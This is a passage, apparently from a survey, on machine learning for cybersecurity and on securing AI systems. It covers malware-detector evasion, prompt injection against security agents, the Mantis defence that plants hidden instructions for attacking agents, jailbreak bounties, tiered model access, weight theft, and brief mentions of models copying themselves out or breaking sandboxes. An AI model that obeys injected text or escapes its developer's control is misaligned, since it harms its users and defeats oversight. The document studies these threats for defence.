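Even with this restriction, attacks often succeed. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train an attack program that chooses which fragments to add and when to try the result on a detector. They trained it against a stand-in detector with different training data from the real target's. The target returned only a verdict of harmless or malicious, with no score to show how close an attempt had come. Across seven Android detectors,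 the attacks succeeded 78.8% of the time on average. Judging by the relative improvements in the paper, earlier methods with the same fragments and information succeeded roughly 57% to 65% of the time.

Reusing the learned strategy on a different detector also gave a success rate 82% higher, in relative terms, than reusing disguised apps that had already fooled the stand-in. A security company that only blocks disguised apps it has already found would therefore miss much of the danger.

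McFadden and colleagues then used their attack for defence, by adversarially training detectors on the malware it had disguised. Attackers then succeeded less than 17% of the time, even with full access to the detector. This is not directly comparable with the 78.8%, which is for attackers who received only verdicts, but the hardened detectors faced the tougher test. Detectors hardened against an older attack were more than five times as vulnerable to the new one. Protection also weakened as attackers acquired fragments that the defenders had not used in training, because the defender has to guess the contents of A in the formula while the attacker can keep adding to it.

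Malware changes over time, so detectors need regular updates. A common way to choose the new training examples is active learning, in which analysts label the samples likely to improve the model most. In the same paper, McFadden and colleagues found that ordinary active learning restored the hardened detectors' accuracy on newer malware but made them easier to fool. A modified version kept both the accuracy and the resistance. A team that measured only how much malware it caught would have thought the ordinary update a success, which is a good reason for the people who update a detector and the people who harden it to share their tests.

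Attacks can also expose ordinary mistakes. *Intriguing Properties* mentions an attack on a malicious-PDF detector. The attack revealed that the detector relied heavily on whether a file contained font objects, which had little to do with malice. Arp and colleagues found the same sort of misleading shortcut in research on Android malware. Fixing the PDF detector's shortcut would make it both harder to fool and better at detecting malicious files.

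### Security agents that read hostile text

A language-model agent that triages alerts reads logs, reported emails and source code, and attackers can write part or all of each. A log may record the username typed in a failed login, so an attacker can put a sentence in front of the model by typing it into the username box. Anyone who offers code to an open-source project can include comments, which a code scanner will read. A phishing email consists entirely of the attacker's words. A security agent is likely to encounter hidden instructions more often than the bank's customer assistant, because its job is to examine suspicious material all day.

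If the agent can disconnect computers, an attacker might use text in a log entry to make it do so. The bank can guard against that by requiring a person's approval. It is much harder to stop the agent from closing an alert about a real break-in, because a triage agent saves time only if it can close alerts.

The defences against prompt injection described earlier offer only partial protection. Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the defences they tested by adapting their attacks, and a security agent's opponents have good reason to do the same. CaMeL, which has one model plan the work without reading any untrusted documents, suits jobs that staff can plan in advance, such as answering the same five questions about every reported email. It is poorly suited to investigations because the next step usually depends on what the last log contained.

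The bank can reduce the damage by keeping its older detection tools and sending their most serious alarms to a person, whatever the agent concludes. It can also have staff review a random sample of the alerts the agent closed. If the agent closes 1,000 alerts a day and one of them is a real attack, a reviewer who checks 50 has only a 5% chance of finding it that day. Sampling is better at revealing a general problem with the agent than at catching a single attack designed to fool it.

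### Prompt injection as a defence

Criminals who use agents have the same problem. An attacking agent runs a command against its target, reads the response and decides what to do next. The response comes from the target's computer, so the defender can write some of what the agent reads. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, used this to build a defensive system called Mantis.

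Mantis adds decoys to the computer it protects, such as a file server that lets anyone in or a login page with an obvious flaw. Honest users have no reason to break into a decoy. When a visitor does, Mantis hides an instruction in the decoy's reply. Terminals and web browsers do not display the hidden text, so a human attacker would probably not notice it, but an agent's model receives it with the rest of the reply. The instruction is written to look like the next step of the attack. Pasquini and colleagues found that this wording worked better than the traditional command to ignore all previous instructions.

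Defenders can choose between two traps. One leads the agent into a "tarpit", an endless set of fake folders where it wastes time and money looking for a file that does not exist. The other, called hacking back, gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine.

The researchers tested Mantis with three publicly available hacking agents, running mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targets were three practice computers from the training site HackTheBox, each containing a secret for the agent to find. All three were rated "very easy", which made the test harder for Mantis because an agent that can quickly find a real flaw has less reason to try a decoy. The researchers ran each combination of agent, model, target and trap ten times, with up to 30 rounds per run.

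The agents found the secret in 134 of 150 runs without Mantis and in 11 of 450 runs, or about 2%, with it. Mantis trapped the agent or took over its machine in about 95% of runs. Most of its failures came when an agent could not break into the decoy after repeated attempts and moved on to a real service without receiving the hidden instruction.

Agents that entered the tarpit kept going deeper and never tried to turn back. The researchers could raise the attacker's costs by listing thousands of folders at every level, since the attacker pays for all the text the model processes. A person would quickly become suspicious of a computer with thousands of folders named after passwords and backups.

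These results are impressive, but the attackers in the experiment were not expecting Mantis. Their agents had no special protection against injected instructions, and nobody redesigned them after the first defeat. Nasr and colleagues criticised tests of defences against prompt injection for a similar weakness. A criminal who knew about Mantis could avoid services that looked too easy to exploit, or run the agent on an isolated machine where hacking back would gain the defender little. The models also date from 2024, so the 95% is weak evidence about the agents that criminals might use now.

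Hacking back also has legal problems. The computer running the agent may belong to an innocent company that the criminal has hacked, and breaking into it could be a crime. Pasquini and colleagues recognise the legal and ethical difficulties and kept their own experiments to isolated machines. The tarpit is easier to justify because everything happens on the defender's computer.

Mantis is hard to classify. Schröer and colleagues would call its technique adversarial AI because it exploits a weakness in a model, and much of the knowledge behind it comes from research on securing language models. But Mantis does not protect a model. Under the two-question test it is ordinary security, since the hidden instructions are hand-written, the defender needs no model, and the protected computer may have nothing to do with AI. In NIST's scheme it belongs to Thwart because it is meant to stop attackers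 who use AI. Sorting papers by technique would put Mantis next to attacks on chatbots, even though a company would buy it for the same reasons it buys a firewall.

It also puts the two directions in conflict. If developers found a way to prevent prompt injection, the bank's customer assistant would be safer, but Mantis would stop working against any criminal whose agent used a protected model. The bank should still want that protection, because its assistant handles customers' accounts every day, while Mantis helps only when an attacking agent follows its injected instructions.

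### AI inside the developers' own defences

AI companies also use their models to protect themselves. OpenAI's post *Security on the Path to AGI* (March 2025) describes AI agents that help the company's security staff detect threats, respond to changes in attackers' tactics and decide what to do. OpenAI uses them to protect its users, systems and intellectual property, as "a supplement alongside conventional threat detection".

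When such an agent watches the servers that hold OpenAI's models, its work belongs to both directions, because it uses a model to protect other models. When the same agent looks for payroll fraud, its work is only machine learning for security. In practice, the two are hard to separate inside an AI company. For example, OpenAI mentions a recent phishing campaign aimed at its employees. A filter that catches one of those emails protects an employee's account, and it also helps protect the model weights if that employee can access them.

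The post gives no detection or false alarm rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much the agents add. OpenAI was also paying the security company SpecterOps to run simulated attacks on its office networks, cloud services and live products. Comparing what the agents and OpenAI's older tools detected during those attacks would be a good way to measure the agents' contribution.

The same post discusses protecting the agents OpenAI sells by training them to resist prompt injection and monitoring what they do. OpenAI's security agents presumably need similar protection, since they also read text from attackers. A hidden instruction might make a customer's agent send an inappropriate email, but it could do more harm through a security agent, which may have access to the logs and networks around the company's most valuable files. A company that uses a model for security therefore also has to protect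 itself from that model.

### One model with two levels of access

A model good enough to protect an AI company can also help someone attack other companies, so Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public in April 2026. Anthropic said that models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to developers who cared less about safety. Only the Glasswing partners could use the model at first. Anthropic said it would release models of this class more widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

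In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so in its restricted cybersecurity programme. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reports that the new ones first had to meet a set of security criteria, so an organisation had to be fairly secure already before it could use the model to become more secure. This requirement is understandable, but it can exclude organisations that need the most help, such as a small water company.

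A week later Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for everyone and Mythos 5 was for approved defenders; only the safeguards differed. Fable's safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. If a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

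The classifiers use one list of blocked topics for two purposes. When a classifier stops Fable from writing an exploit, it protects other people's software, which is machine learning for security. When it stops a rival from collecting Fable's answers, it is a model protecting another model, so this use belongs to both directions.

Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could break the safeguards. More than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model behave as though it had no safeguards. The AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before many people use them. It therefore keeps the traffic on these models for 30 days, which is a drawback for any bank that sends it confidential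 code.

A classifier often cannot infer from a request why someone is making it. A tester hired by a hospital to break into its network needs the same exploit as a criminal. In an example OpenAI published with GPT-5.5, a user asks for a working demonstration of a serious flaw in React, software that many websites use. The ordinary version either flags the conversation or declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner that checks whether a site has the flaw. The version for approved users builds the demonstration.

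OpenAI addresses this problem by checking users. It launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, early in 2026 and added more levels in April, when Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's much smaller group of partners. People who pass stricter checks get more capable tools, and the top level included GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, security skills and planned defensive work, and does not approve them automatically.

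Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. In October it replaced the single access level of its own verification scheme with three (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026) and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. In November it released the latest versions of the paired models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that companies with an enterprise account can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the scheme, through a code-scanning product called Claude Security. This seems a sensible compromise, because a company that wants to check its own code does not need a model that will attack any target the company names.

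In early tests, Fable 5.2's classifiers blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than the previous version's. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as strong. That could be true, because attackers are rare and most of the blocked requests may have been harmless, like most of the alarms from the bank's intrusion detector. But a classifier that missed more dangerous requests would also block fewer overall, so judging Anthropic's claim requires knowing how many dangerous requests got through.

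Tiered access gives a few companies power over everyone else's security, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued. A security firm may lose business to a competitor whose application for access succeeded. Governments can also cut off access. On 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended both because of a US export control order. The order banned use by foreign nationals wherever they were, and worldwide access to Fable returned about two weeks later (Fortune, 2026). The order was meant to keep Mythos 5 from the wrong people, but for organisations that had begun to rely on the model, it had the same effect as an attack on its availability.

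### A better defender is worth more to a thief

All this suggests that as machine learning becomes more useful for security, securing it becomes more important. A criminal could use a stolen copy of the bank's phishing filter to test messages in private, but nobody would spend millions to steal it. A model that finds flaws in every major browser is a much better target, and each improvement that helps defenders also makes it more useful to a thief.

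Splitting one model into two versions does not reduce this risk. Since Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model and the classifiers are separate systems, someone who stole the weights behind Fable would presumably have Mythos. The thief would also avoid the identity checks and the 30-day records, and Anthropic could not cut off access by closing an account.

Misuse of an account is less serious than theft of the weights, because Anthropic can end an account's access but nobody can recall stolen weights. However, misuse becomes more likely as more organisations get access. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting its access fall into the wrong hands, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 39%. With 200, it is 87%. In April, contractors used Mythos Preview without permission, which shows that such failures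 happen.

The main objection is that a thief gains little by stealing something that anyone can download. The benefit of a theft depends on a comparison:

gain from theft = what the stolen model can do − what the best freely available model can do

If an open-weight model matched Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws, criminals would not need to steal Mythos to do this. Identity checks would then do little to stop attackers, while still keeping out some honest defenders. How much a model's weights need protecting therefore depends on how far it is ahead of open-weight models, not just on how capable it is.

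There is some evidence that leads shrink quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares its models on two security tests. One measures how many of 1,829 published flaws a model can find again, and the other, CyScenarioBench, is a set of security challenges:

| Model | Published flaws found again | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.3% | 61.7% |
| Opus 5.5, safeguards off | 81.3% | 67.6% |
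| Mythos 5.2 | 89.6% | 76.3% |

Opus 5.5 belongs to a cheaper and less restricted line of models than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had limited to a small set of vetted organisations. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 still did better on both tests. Abilities that need special permission in one model can evidently become ordinary in the next. However, these are one company's models, and customers normally use Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on. The table does not show how close any open-weight model has come. AISLE's result with small open models is weak evidence on this, because it tested whether they could recognise known flaws.

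New releases also renew a developer's lead. Anthropic released three new versions of Mythos between June and November, and from 5.1 to 5.2 the share of published flaws that the model missed fell from 21.7% to 10.4%. (Published flaws may appear in a model's training data, so the scores could overstate how well it would find new ones.) If an open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview, the April weights would be nearly worthless to a thief, but the November weights would still be valuable. The argument therefore holds for a developer's newest models, as long as the developer stays ahead, and gets weaker for each older one.

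The spread of open-weight models lowers the gain from stealing weights, but it doesn't help defenders. If criminals can download a model as good as Mythos, guarding Anthropic's copy does nothing to keep that ability from them, and the best remaining protection is to fix software flaws before the criminals find them. Money spent on securing old weights would then be better spent on the people who maintain the software.

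A thief might also prefer to steal the flaws a model has found rather than the model itself. Maintainers have yet to patch most of the candidate flaws from Anthropic's open-source work, and a stolen list of the real ones would save an attacker the work of searching, even if free models were good at it. In April Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for many unrepaired flaws, which would let it prove later that it had known the details without revealing them sooner. The details still have to be stored somewhere, so an AI company that finds flaws with machine learning has more to protect until users install the patches.

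## Why AI safety researchers took up both directions

AI safety researchers mostly worry about AI systems that cause unintended harm, and some worry most about future systems too powerful for anyone to control. They have listed both directions among their research problems since at least 2021, though phishing filters and isolated servers can seem remote from these concerns. Their reasons for working on security differ from a bank's.

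### Three premises and a missing step

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues divided safety research into four areas. Robustness means building models that withstand attackers and unusual events. Monitoring means detecting misuse and hidden behaviour. Alignment means building models that pursue what people value, even when those values are hard to write down. Systemic safety means using machine learning to reduce dangers in a model's surroundings, such as insecure computers or rash decisions by political leaders in a crisis.

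Hendrycks and colleagues put adversarial attacks on models under robustness and backdoors under monitoring. They put "ML for Cybersecurity" under systemic safety, in a different part of the list. Their case for it has three premises:

1. Attackers can take control of AI systems by exploiting flaws in the ordinary software around them.
2. Some models are unsuitable for wide distribution, so developers have to keep them on secure computers.
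3. Machine learning may make cyberattacks cheaper, larger, faster and harder to notice, and cyberattacks can damage power grids and other infrastructure.

Some AI safety researchers conclude that the field should use machine learning to build better defences. Their suggestions include models that detect intruders, recognise malicious code in compiled programs, flag programs that send data they should not, and find and patch flaws. A model might also predict the next phase of an attack. The researchers would judge its warnings by how early they came, how many were real, how many attacks they caught and how well the model explained each warning.

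The first two premises are reasons to secure AI systems. If hackers can steer a company's delivery robots through an unpatched web server, the company should patch the server. If a model is too dangerous to spread, its developer needs to store it in isolation and carefully control who can access it. These measures don't require machine learning, yet every project on the list uses it as the tool. Only the third premise is about harm to people and systems that may have nothing to do with AI.

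The argument therefore also depends on the claim that machine learning secures computers better than ordinary security engineering does. Hendrycks and colleagues do not argue for this, partly because they define their subject as machine learning research, which excludes guards and isolated networks. They also expected most of their readers to be machine learning researchers. Hendrycks later confirmed that this was the target audience and hoped that more than a third of that community would work on safety.

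This suggests a more modest argument that is sound. Someone who has spent ten years training neural networks can probably contribute more by building a malware detector than by configuring a firewall. But this argument concerns how machine learning researchers should spend their time, so a funder who wants to protect model weights could accept it and still hire security engineers.

Later evidence, such as the results of the AI Cyber Challenge, supports the missing step for finding flaws. The evidence is weaker for protecting model weights, since most of the routes to theft that RAND listed are not specific to AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* points out that organisations often fail to use existing best practices because of how they develop, deploy and manage their systems. If a company leaves known flaws unpatched for a year, a better tool for finding flaws will mostly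 add to the ones it has yet to fix.

The case for making models themselves robust does not have this gap, because fooling a model is already a machine learning problem. Safety researchers also have a reason to care about robustness that a bank does not. Developers may train one model to earn high scores from another model that stands in for human judgement. The score is the answer's true value plus some error, so a model that searches hard for high scores will tend to find answers with large errors that raise the score. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to an evasion attack and want scoring models that can withstand such a search, even though no person is attacking them.

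### From clearly defensive work to offensive agents

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) restated the case in terms of existential risk, the risk that something permanently curtails humanity's potential. Hendrycks later explained that the 2021 paper had mostly avoided the subject because much of its academic audience would not have been receptive.

AI safety researchers give three reasons for using machine learning in cyberdefence. Thieves could copy a powerful AI system from a poorly secured computer and spread it widely. Hackers could redirect a system towards harmful ends. And large automated cyberattacks could cause political turbulence and conflict between great powers, which would push governments to develop devastating new weapons, possibly including AI.

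The motives about theft and hijacking are close to the first two premises from 2021 and have the same gap. The motive about war depends on a long chain of events. Hendrycks and Mazeika's general answer to such complaints is that failures in complex systems rarely have one root cause, so it is a mistake to demand that every piece of safety work directly block a specific disaster. That is reasonable, but it would justify almost anything that makes war less likely, including ordinary diplomacy, so it does not show why AI safety researchers in particular should work on intrusion detection.

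In *Open problems in AI X-Risk*, Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) gave a more direct reason to work on machine learning for security. They thought cyberattacks would be among the fastest ways for a superintelligent system to influence the world. If so, repairing ordinary software would limit what an uncontrolled AI system could do. This is probably the best safety argument for such work, because it connects the work to loss of control without relying on political events such as a war.

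Both papers that Hendrycks led limit the work to techniques that are "clearly defensive". The 2022 paper includes threat detectors, for example, but excludes automated penetration testers, which break into a system to find its weaknesses. The 2021 paper explains the limit by suggesting that attack and defence may become less symmetrical. At present, someone who learns how to break into a system usually also learns what to repair. If attackers gained a large, lasting advantage, the same knowledge would help them more than it helped defenders.

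Automated flaw-finding was always hard to fit within this limit. The 2021 list already included models that find flaws in code, and an attacker can start from any flaw that a defender can prove. Developers have since gone well past the limit with models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which can write working exploits. Anthropic and OpenAI now rely largely on restricting access to such abilities instead of avoiding them.

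Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, reject the limit outright. Their argument starts from what an attack costs. Trying the same kind of attack on many targets is profitable when:

p × v > c

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, v is what a success is worth to the attacker, and c is the cost of an attempt. If an attempt costs $2 and a success brings in $1,000, the attacker makes money if more than one attempt in 500 succeeds. Skilled human labour used to keep c high, so criminals either concentrated on valuable targets or ran crude automated attacks on everyone. An AI agent that adapts to each target at low cost makes small organisations worth attacking too.

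Zhuo and colleagues then argue that developers' safeguards cannot prevent this, because attackers can download an open-weight model and remove its restrictions. Defenders therefore need offensive agents of their own to learn which flaws attackers are likely to exploit. Zhuo and colleagues propose three controls. Developers would measure each agent's offensive ability and use the result to decide who may run it and where. The strongest agents would work only on isolated copies of real systems, with a record of everything they did. Developers would also use the results to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws, and could release these agents more widely.

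One objection is that criminals may not adopt AI agents on a large scale, because agents are unreliable and a failed attack can expose the attacker. Zhuo and colleagues reply that early phishing kits were also unreliable, but criminals used them because they were cheap. Their reply seems right. Part of the debate is already out of date. In February 2026 the same researchers described agents trained to find previously unknown flaws as underexplored, and two months later Anthropic began Project Glasswing.

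Their controls are more doubtful. An isolated practice network contains an offensive agent only until someone steals the agent's weights, so a developer who gives up the old limit needs much better weight security. It may also be hard to train an agent that understands a flaw well enough to repair it but cannot help anyone exploit it. Zhuo and colleagues themselves call the responsible use of these abilities a significant challenge.

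Developers therefore no longer follow the ban on automated penetration testers. The concern behind the ban is still sound, but it applies much less to weight security. For example, requiring two employees to approve any copying of the weights gives an attacker no new tool.

### A stolen model leaves its safeguards behind

In 2022, Ladish and Heim's *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* set out a safety argument for securing model weights that does not depend on machine learning being a good security tool. At the time, Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team and Heim worked on AI governance. They start from the view that artificial general intelligence could cause human extinction if its developers are careless. They expect governments to want the technology and to hack the companies that build it, along with their suppliers and perhaps the researchers who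 advise on AI strategy.

Theft could give a powerful system to a group that is less careful than the original developer and could not have built the system alone. The fear of theft, or of losing a lead, could also make careful developers hurry. Ladish and Heim therefore expect better security to reduce both risks.

AI safety researchers did not expect securing machine learning systems to be easy. They noted that the GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, each of whom presumably had a laptop and some access to the model, and that the Linux kernel, which many of the servers involved run on, has more than 20 million lines of code. They also mentioned a 2022 break-in at the chip designer Nvidia, which early reports suggested might have been the work of teenagers.

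The argument has become stronger as developers have added more safeguards. Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't get the safeguards that run outside the model, such as Fable's classifiers. The weights do contain other safeguards, such as a trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but Zhuo and colleagues note that further training on a small dataset can remove that tendency. So most of the work a developer does to make a model safe protects the public only while the developer controls the weights.

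Open-weight models raise the same problem. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026) describe the release of weights as irreversible and the safeguards in such models as relatively easy to remove. They consider careful filtering of the training data the hardest safeguard to remove, because a model can't be made to reveal dangerous knowledge it never learned. Theft of the weights has the same effect as their release, except that the developer may not know it has happened.

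A model might also copy itself out of its developer's systems without permission. Hendrycks and Mazeika list AI systems spreading backups of themselves as a possible failure. A limit on how much data can leave a building works the same way whether the sender is a spy or a model. But a model that writes its developer's code and helps run the developer's servers has an insider's access, and insiders are harder to stop than outsiders.

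A reader of Ladish and Heim's post objected that very little research on making AI more capable spreads through espionage. This was a fair point in 2022, when researchers published many of their methods. But a competitor who steals a model's weights can use them without paying for the training that a published method would still require. The reader agreed that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want, should not leak, and this is the case that matters most for safety.

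Open-weight models are a more serious problem. Casper and colleagues report estimates that these models trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. If an open-weight developer is going to release a similar ability anyway, perfect security for a closed model's weights delays the spread of that ability by roughly that long.

How much a delay helps depends on what people can do with it. In a few months, software companies can repair many of the flaws that attackers might otherwise have exploited with a stolen model, but nobody can make people immune to a new biological weapon that quickly. Securing model weights does much less against that kind of danger unless the developers of open-weight models also refrain from releasing similarly capable models.

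In a later talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish recalled the 2022 post and said that companies could not yet protect themselves against states. He thought they could solve the problem, but only with considerable work.

### Would companies pay for it anyway?

Banks lose money to hackers and AI companies lose valuable property to thieves, so both have reasons to pay for security. If they will pay for it without encouragement, safety researchers might achieve more by working on something nobody else will fund.

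Hendrycks and Mazeika offered a partial answer in 2022 by rating research problems from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much progress extra resources would probably bring). They called the ratings rough estimates. Trojans are the same as the backdoors discussed in earlier sections.

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
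| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Trojans | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Cyberdefence was the only one of the twelve rated problems to get the top mark for tractability. It also got the top mark for neglectedness, even though companies had been selling security products for decades. A year earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had written that there was very little research on deep learning for cybersecurity.

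That rating is out of date for flaw-finding, because DARPA, Anthropic and OpenAI have spent heavily on it. An AI safety group with a small budget would add little by building another flaw-finder. It could do more by helping people who cannot pay, such as volunteer maintainers of open-source software.

Low adoption is also a reason to doubt that the market will solve every problem. Casper and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. Developing better methods will not create those incentives.

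The objection is weaker for weight security, because if a foreign government stole a model's weights, much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat such harm to outsiders as a common reason for neglect.

### Side effects on general capabilities

Safety research can backfire if it makes AI systems more capable in general and so hastens the development of dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such side effects capabilities externalities. They ask researchers to measure a method's effect on general capabilities as well as on safety, and to prefer methods that improve safety without adding much general capability.

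Suppose one method raises the share of malware a model catches from 90% to 95% and leaves its score on general programming problems at 50%. Another raises the two figures to 97% and 60%. A security company would choose the second, but Hendrycks and Mazeika would consider the first a clearer gain for safety, because better programming ability could help or harm it.

In 2022, most machine learning for security looked fairly harmless by this standard. Woodside and Hendrycks described much of it as engineering that did not influence general models. They also expected security work to benefit from general models, which would get better at analysing code as they reasoned better and handled longer sequences.

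They were right about that, which makes the objection stronger now. The models that find flaws best are general ones, and the abilities that help them follow a bug through a large program also help them write software. Zhuo and colleagues recommend using reinforcement learning to train agents on practice networks, because success is easy to measure when an exploit either works or fails. Such training would also give a model practice at planning, which is on Hendrycks and Mazeika's checklist of general capabilities.

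There is a good reply, though it narrows the work that safety researchers should do. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety researchers do not need to advance general capabilities, because plenty of other people already do, and safety researchers can use the results. A safety group could therefore apply an existing model to neglected software or test whether the model's patches work, and leave training stronger hacking agents to others. That would still reduce harm without adding much to general capabilities.

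Weight security hardly raises this problem. Isolating a network does not make the model on it more intelligent, and it may slow down the researchers who use it. The main risk is overconfidence, since a company that trusts its security might train a model it would otherwise have considered too dangerous. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss a similar objection to safety work in general. They answer that many companies had no credible safety effort, so false confidence was a problem to guard against later. Leading developers now have security programmes, so that warning applies to them.

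### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Good weight security limits who can access a model and how much becomes public about its defences. This can also keep out academics, journalists and officials who might discover that the model is dangerous. Secrecy may also intensify a race between companies, because a company that doesn't know how far its rivals have got may assume they are far along and hurry.

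The problem is greatest for models that a company uses only internally. Casper and colleagues write that developers first use their most capable models inside the company, without external oversight, and increasingly use AI to run safety evaluations. A company could cite security as a reason to refuse any outside check on either practice.

The best reply is that evaluators can study a model without taking a copy of it. They could run tests on the developer's machines, through a connection that gives them deep access but doesn't let the weights out. Casper and colleagues recommend research on secure infrastructure for outside evaluators and on ways for authorities to learn about important internal uses. They also propose hardware that could let a company prove it is keeping its commitments without revealing proprietary information.

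This shows that companies can keep weights secret and still let outsiders scrutinize their models, but it does not make them do so. Much of the technology is still a research goal, and for now outsiders depend on what developers choose to publish. Developers who want public support for stronger security would have a much better case if they also gave outside evaluators more access.

Using machine learning for security also requires secrecy, but usually for a shorter time. A software flaw is sensitive only until users have installed the patch, whereas a model's weights stay sensitive until an equally capable model is freely available.

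### Where the 2026 agenda puts them

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its first edition, in 2025, covered three main areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. In the new edition, Casper and colleagues added a fourth, societal resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

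Research on using AI for cyberdefence now belongs to this fourth area. Work on making models resist attacks falls under the development area, where Casper and colleagues cite a competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems. The two directions were also in different parts of the list in 2021.

The reason for including cyberdefence has changed, however. In 2021 the insecurity of ordinary computers mattered partly because AI systems ran on them. In 2026 researchers emphasise protecting society, including critical infrastructure, from people who attack it with AI. Casper and colleagues report that new models have increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, and they expect attackers to obtain abilities like those of Mythos within months. Of the three premises from 2021, the one about cheaper and larger attacks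 is now the main reason for including cyberdefence.

If attackers search for flaws at machine speed, defenders plausibly need machine learning to keep up, whereas it was never clear that they needed it to guard a file of weights. Casper and colleagues also ask for research on rapid patching.

They have also loosened the old limit by calling for "defense-favoring" capabilities, a standard that would allow a tool attackers could use as long as defenders gained more from it. This is more realistic now that one model can both write exploits and repair flaws, but it is harder to apply. A malware detector is easy to tell apart from a penetration tester, but whether a flaw-finder favours defenders depends on who gets it first, how quickly defenders install patches and whether anyone steals it.

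Work on securing machine learning is more scattered. Besides robustness, Casper and colleagues discuss secure testing by outsiders as part of risk assessment. They cover agents at length in a companion report, whose principles include giving an agent only the permissions it needs. Gekker and colleagues, who start from security instead of safety, rank both directions in a single list, placing AI that writes more secure code directly below confidential computing for model weights.

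## How funders and governments have divided the work

Funders differ in how they divide work between using machine learning for security and securing machine learning systems, and some have changed their approach over time. OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program, for example, has changed several times since 2023, and OpenAI has published enough about it to trace those changes.

### OpenAI's grants

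In 2023 OpenAI set aside $1 million for the programme, to award in increments of $10,000 as money, credits for using its models, or an equivalent. It strongly preferred practical uses of AI in defence and would not consider offensive projects. The launch notice suggested 16 projects, nearly all of which applied machine learning to security tasks such as sorting incidents, patching flaws and helping programmers move old code into safer languages. The clear exception was a project to help protect the models themselves by improving confidential computing on GPUs, the chips that run most large models.

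The projects OpenAI went on to fund were more mixed. In OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024), the company reported more than 600 applications and described eight of the projects it had supported:

| Grantee | Work | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| David Wagner's lab, Berkeley | Defending language models against prompt injection | Securing machine learning |
| Mithril Security | Running models in secure enclaves, so that even the provider's administrators cannot read customers' data | Securing machine learning |
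| Adam Breuer's lab, Dartmouth | Stopping attackers from reconstructing a model's training data | Securing machine learning |
| Coguard | Finding software that people have set up insecurely | Machine learning for security |
| Boston University | Making language models better at finding and fixing flaws in code | Machine learning for security |
| University of California, Santa Cruz | Agents that respond to network intruders on their own | Machine learning for security |
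| MIT | Automating red teaming, and testing agents in hacking contests | Machine learning for security |
| Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro | Teaching investigators, journalists and students to use language models | Mostly machine learning for security |

Three of the eight projects protect models or their data. Mithril's is the least clear case because it keeps the customer's data secret. It still counts as securing machine learning, since its enclaves are part of the equipment that serves the model.

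MIT's project is an odd fit with the ban on offensive work because its agent plans an attack, carries it out and reports the result, as a criminal's agent might. OpenAI presumably accepted it because the attacks were simulated and meant to help defenders. Hendrycks and Mazeika's stricter 2022 limit, which ruled out automated penetration testers, would probably have excluded it.

OpenAI chose the eight projects in the table as examples and gave no amounts for them, so the table does not show how the company divided its money. By March 2025, OpenAI had funded 28 projects from more than 1,000 applications, or fewer than 3%.

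That month OpenAI announced five priorities for new grants. Three applied machine learning to security: patching software, detecting and responding to skilled intruders, and making AI work more reliably with existing security tools. The other two were about securing machine learning, by keeping private training data from leaking and making AI agents harder to attack. Only one of the 16 earlier suggestions had been about protecting models. By then OpenAI had begun selling agents that act on the web for their users, so it had its own reasons to want this research.

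OpenAI also pays outsiders who report flaws in its systems and products, and in the same announcement it raised the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000. Much of that money goes toward securing machine learning, but a count of research grants would not include it.

### The turn to large-scale defence

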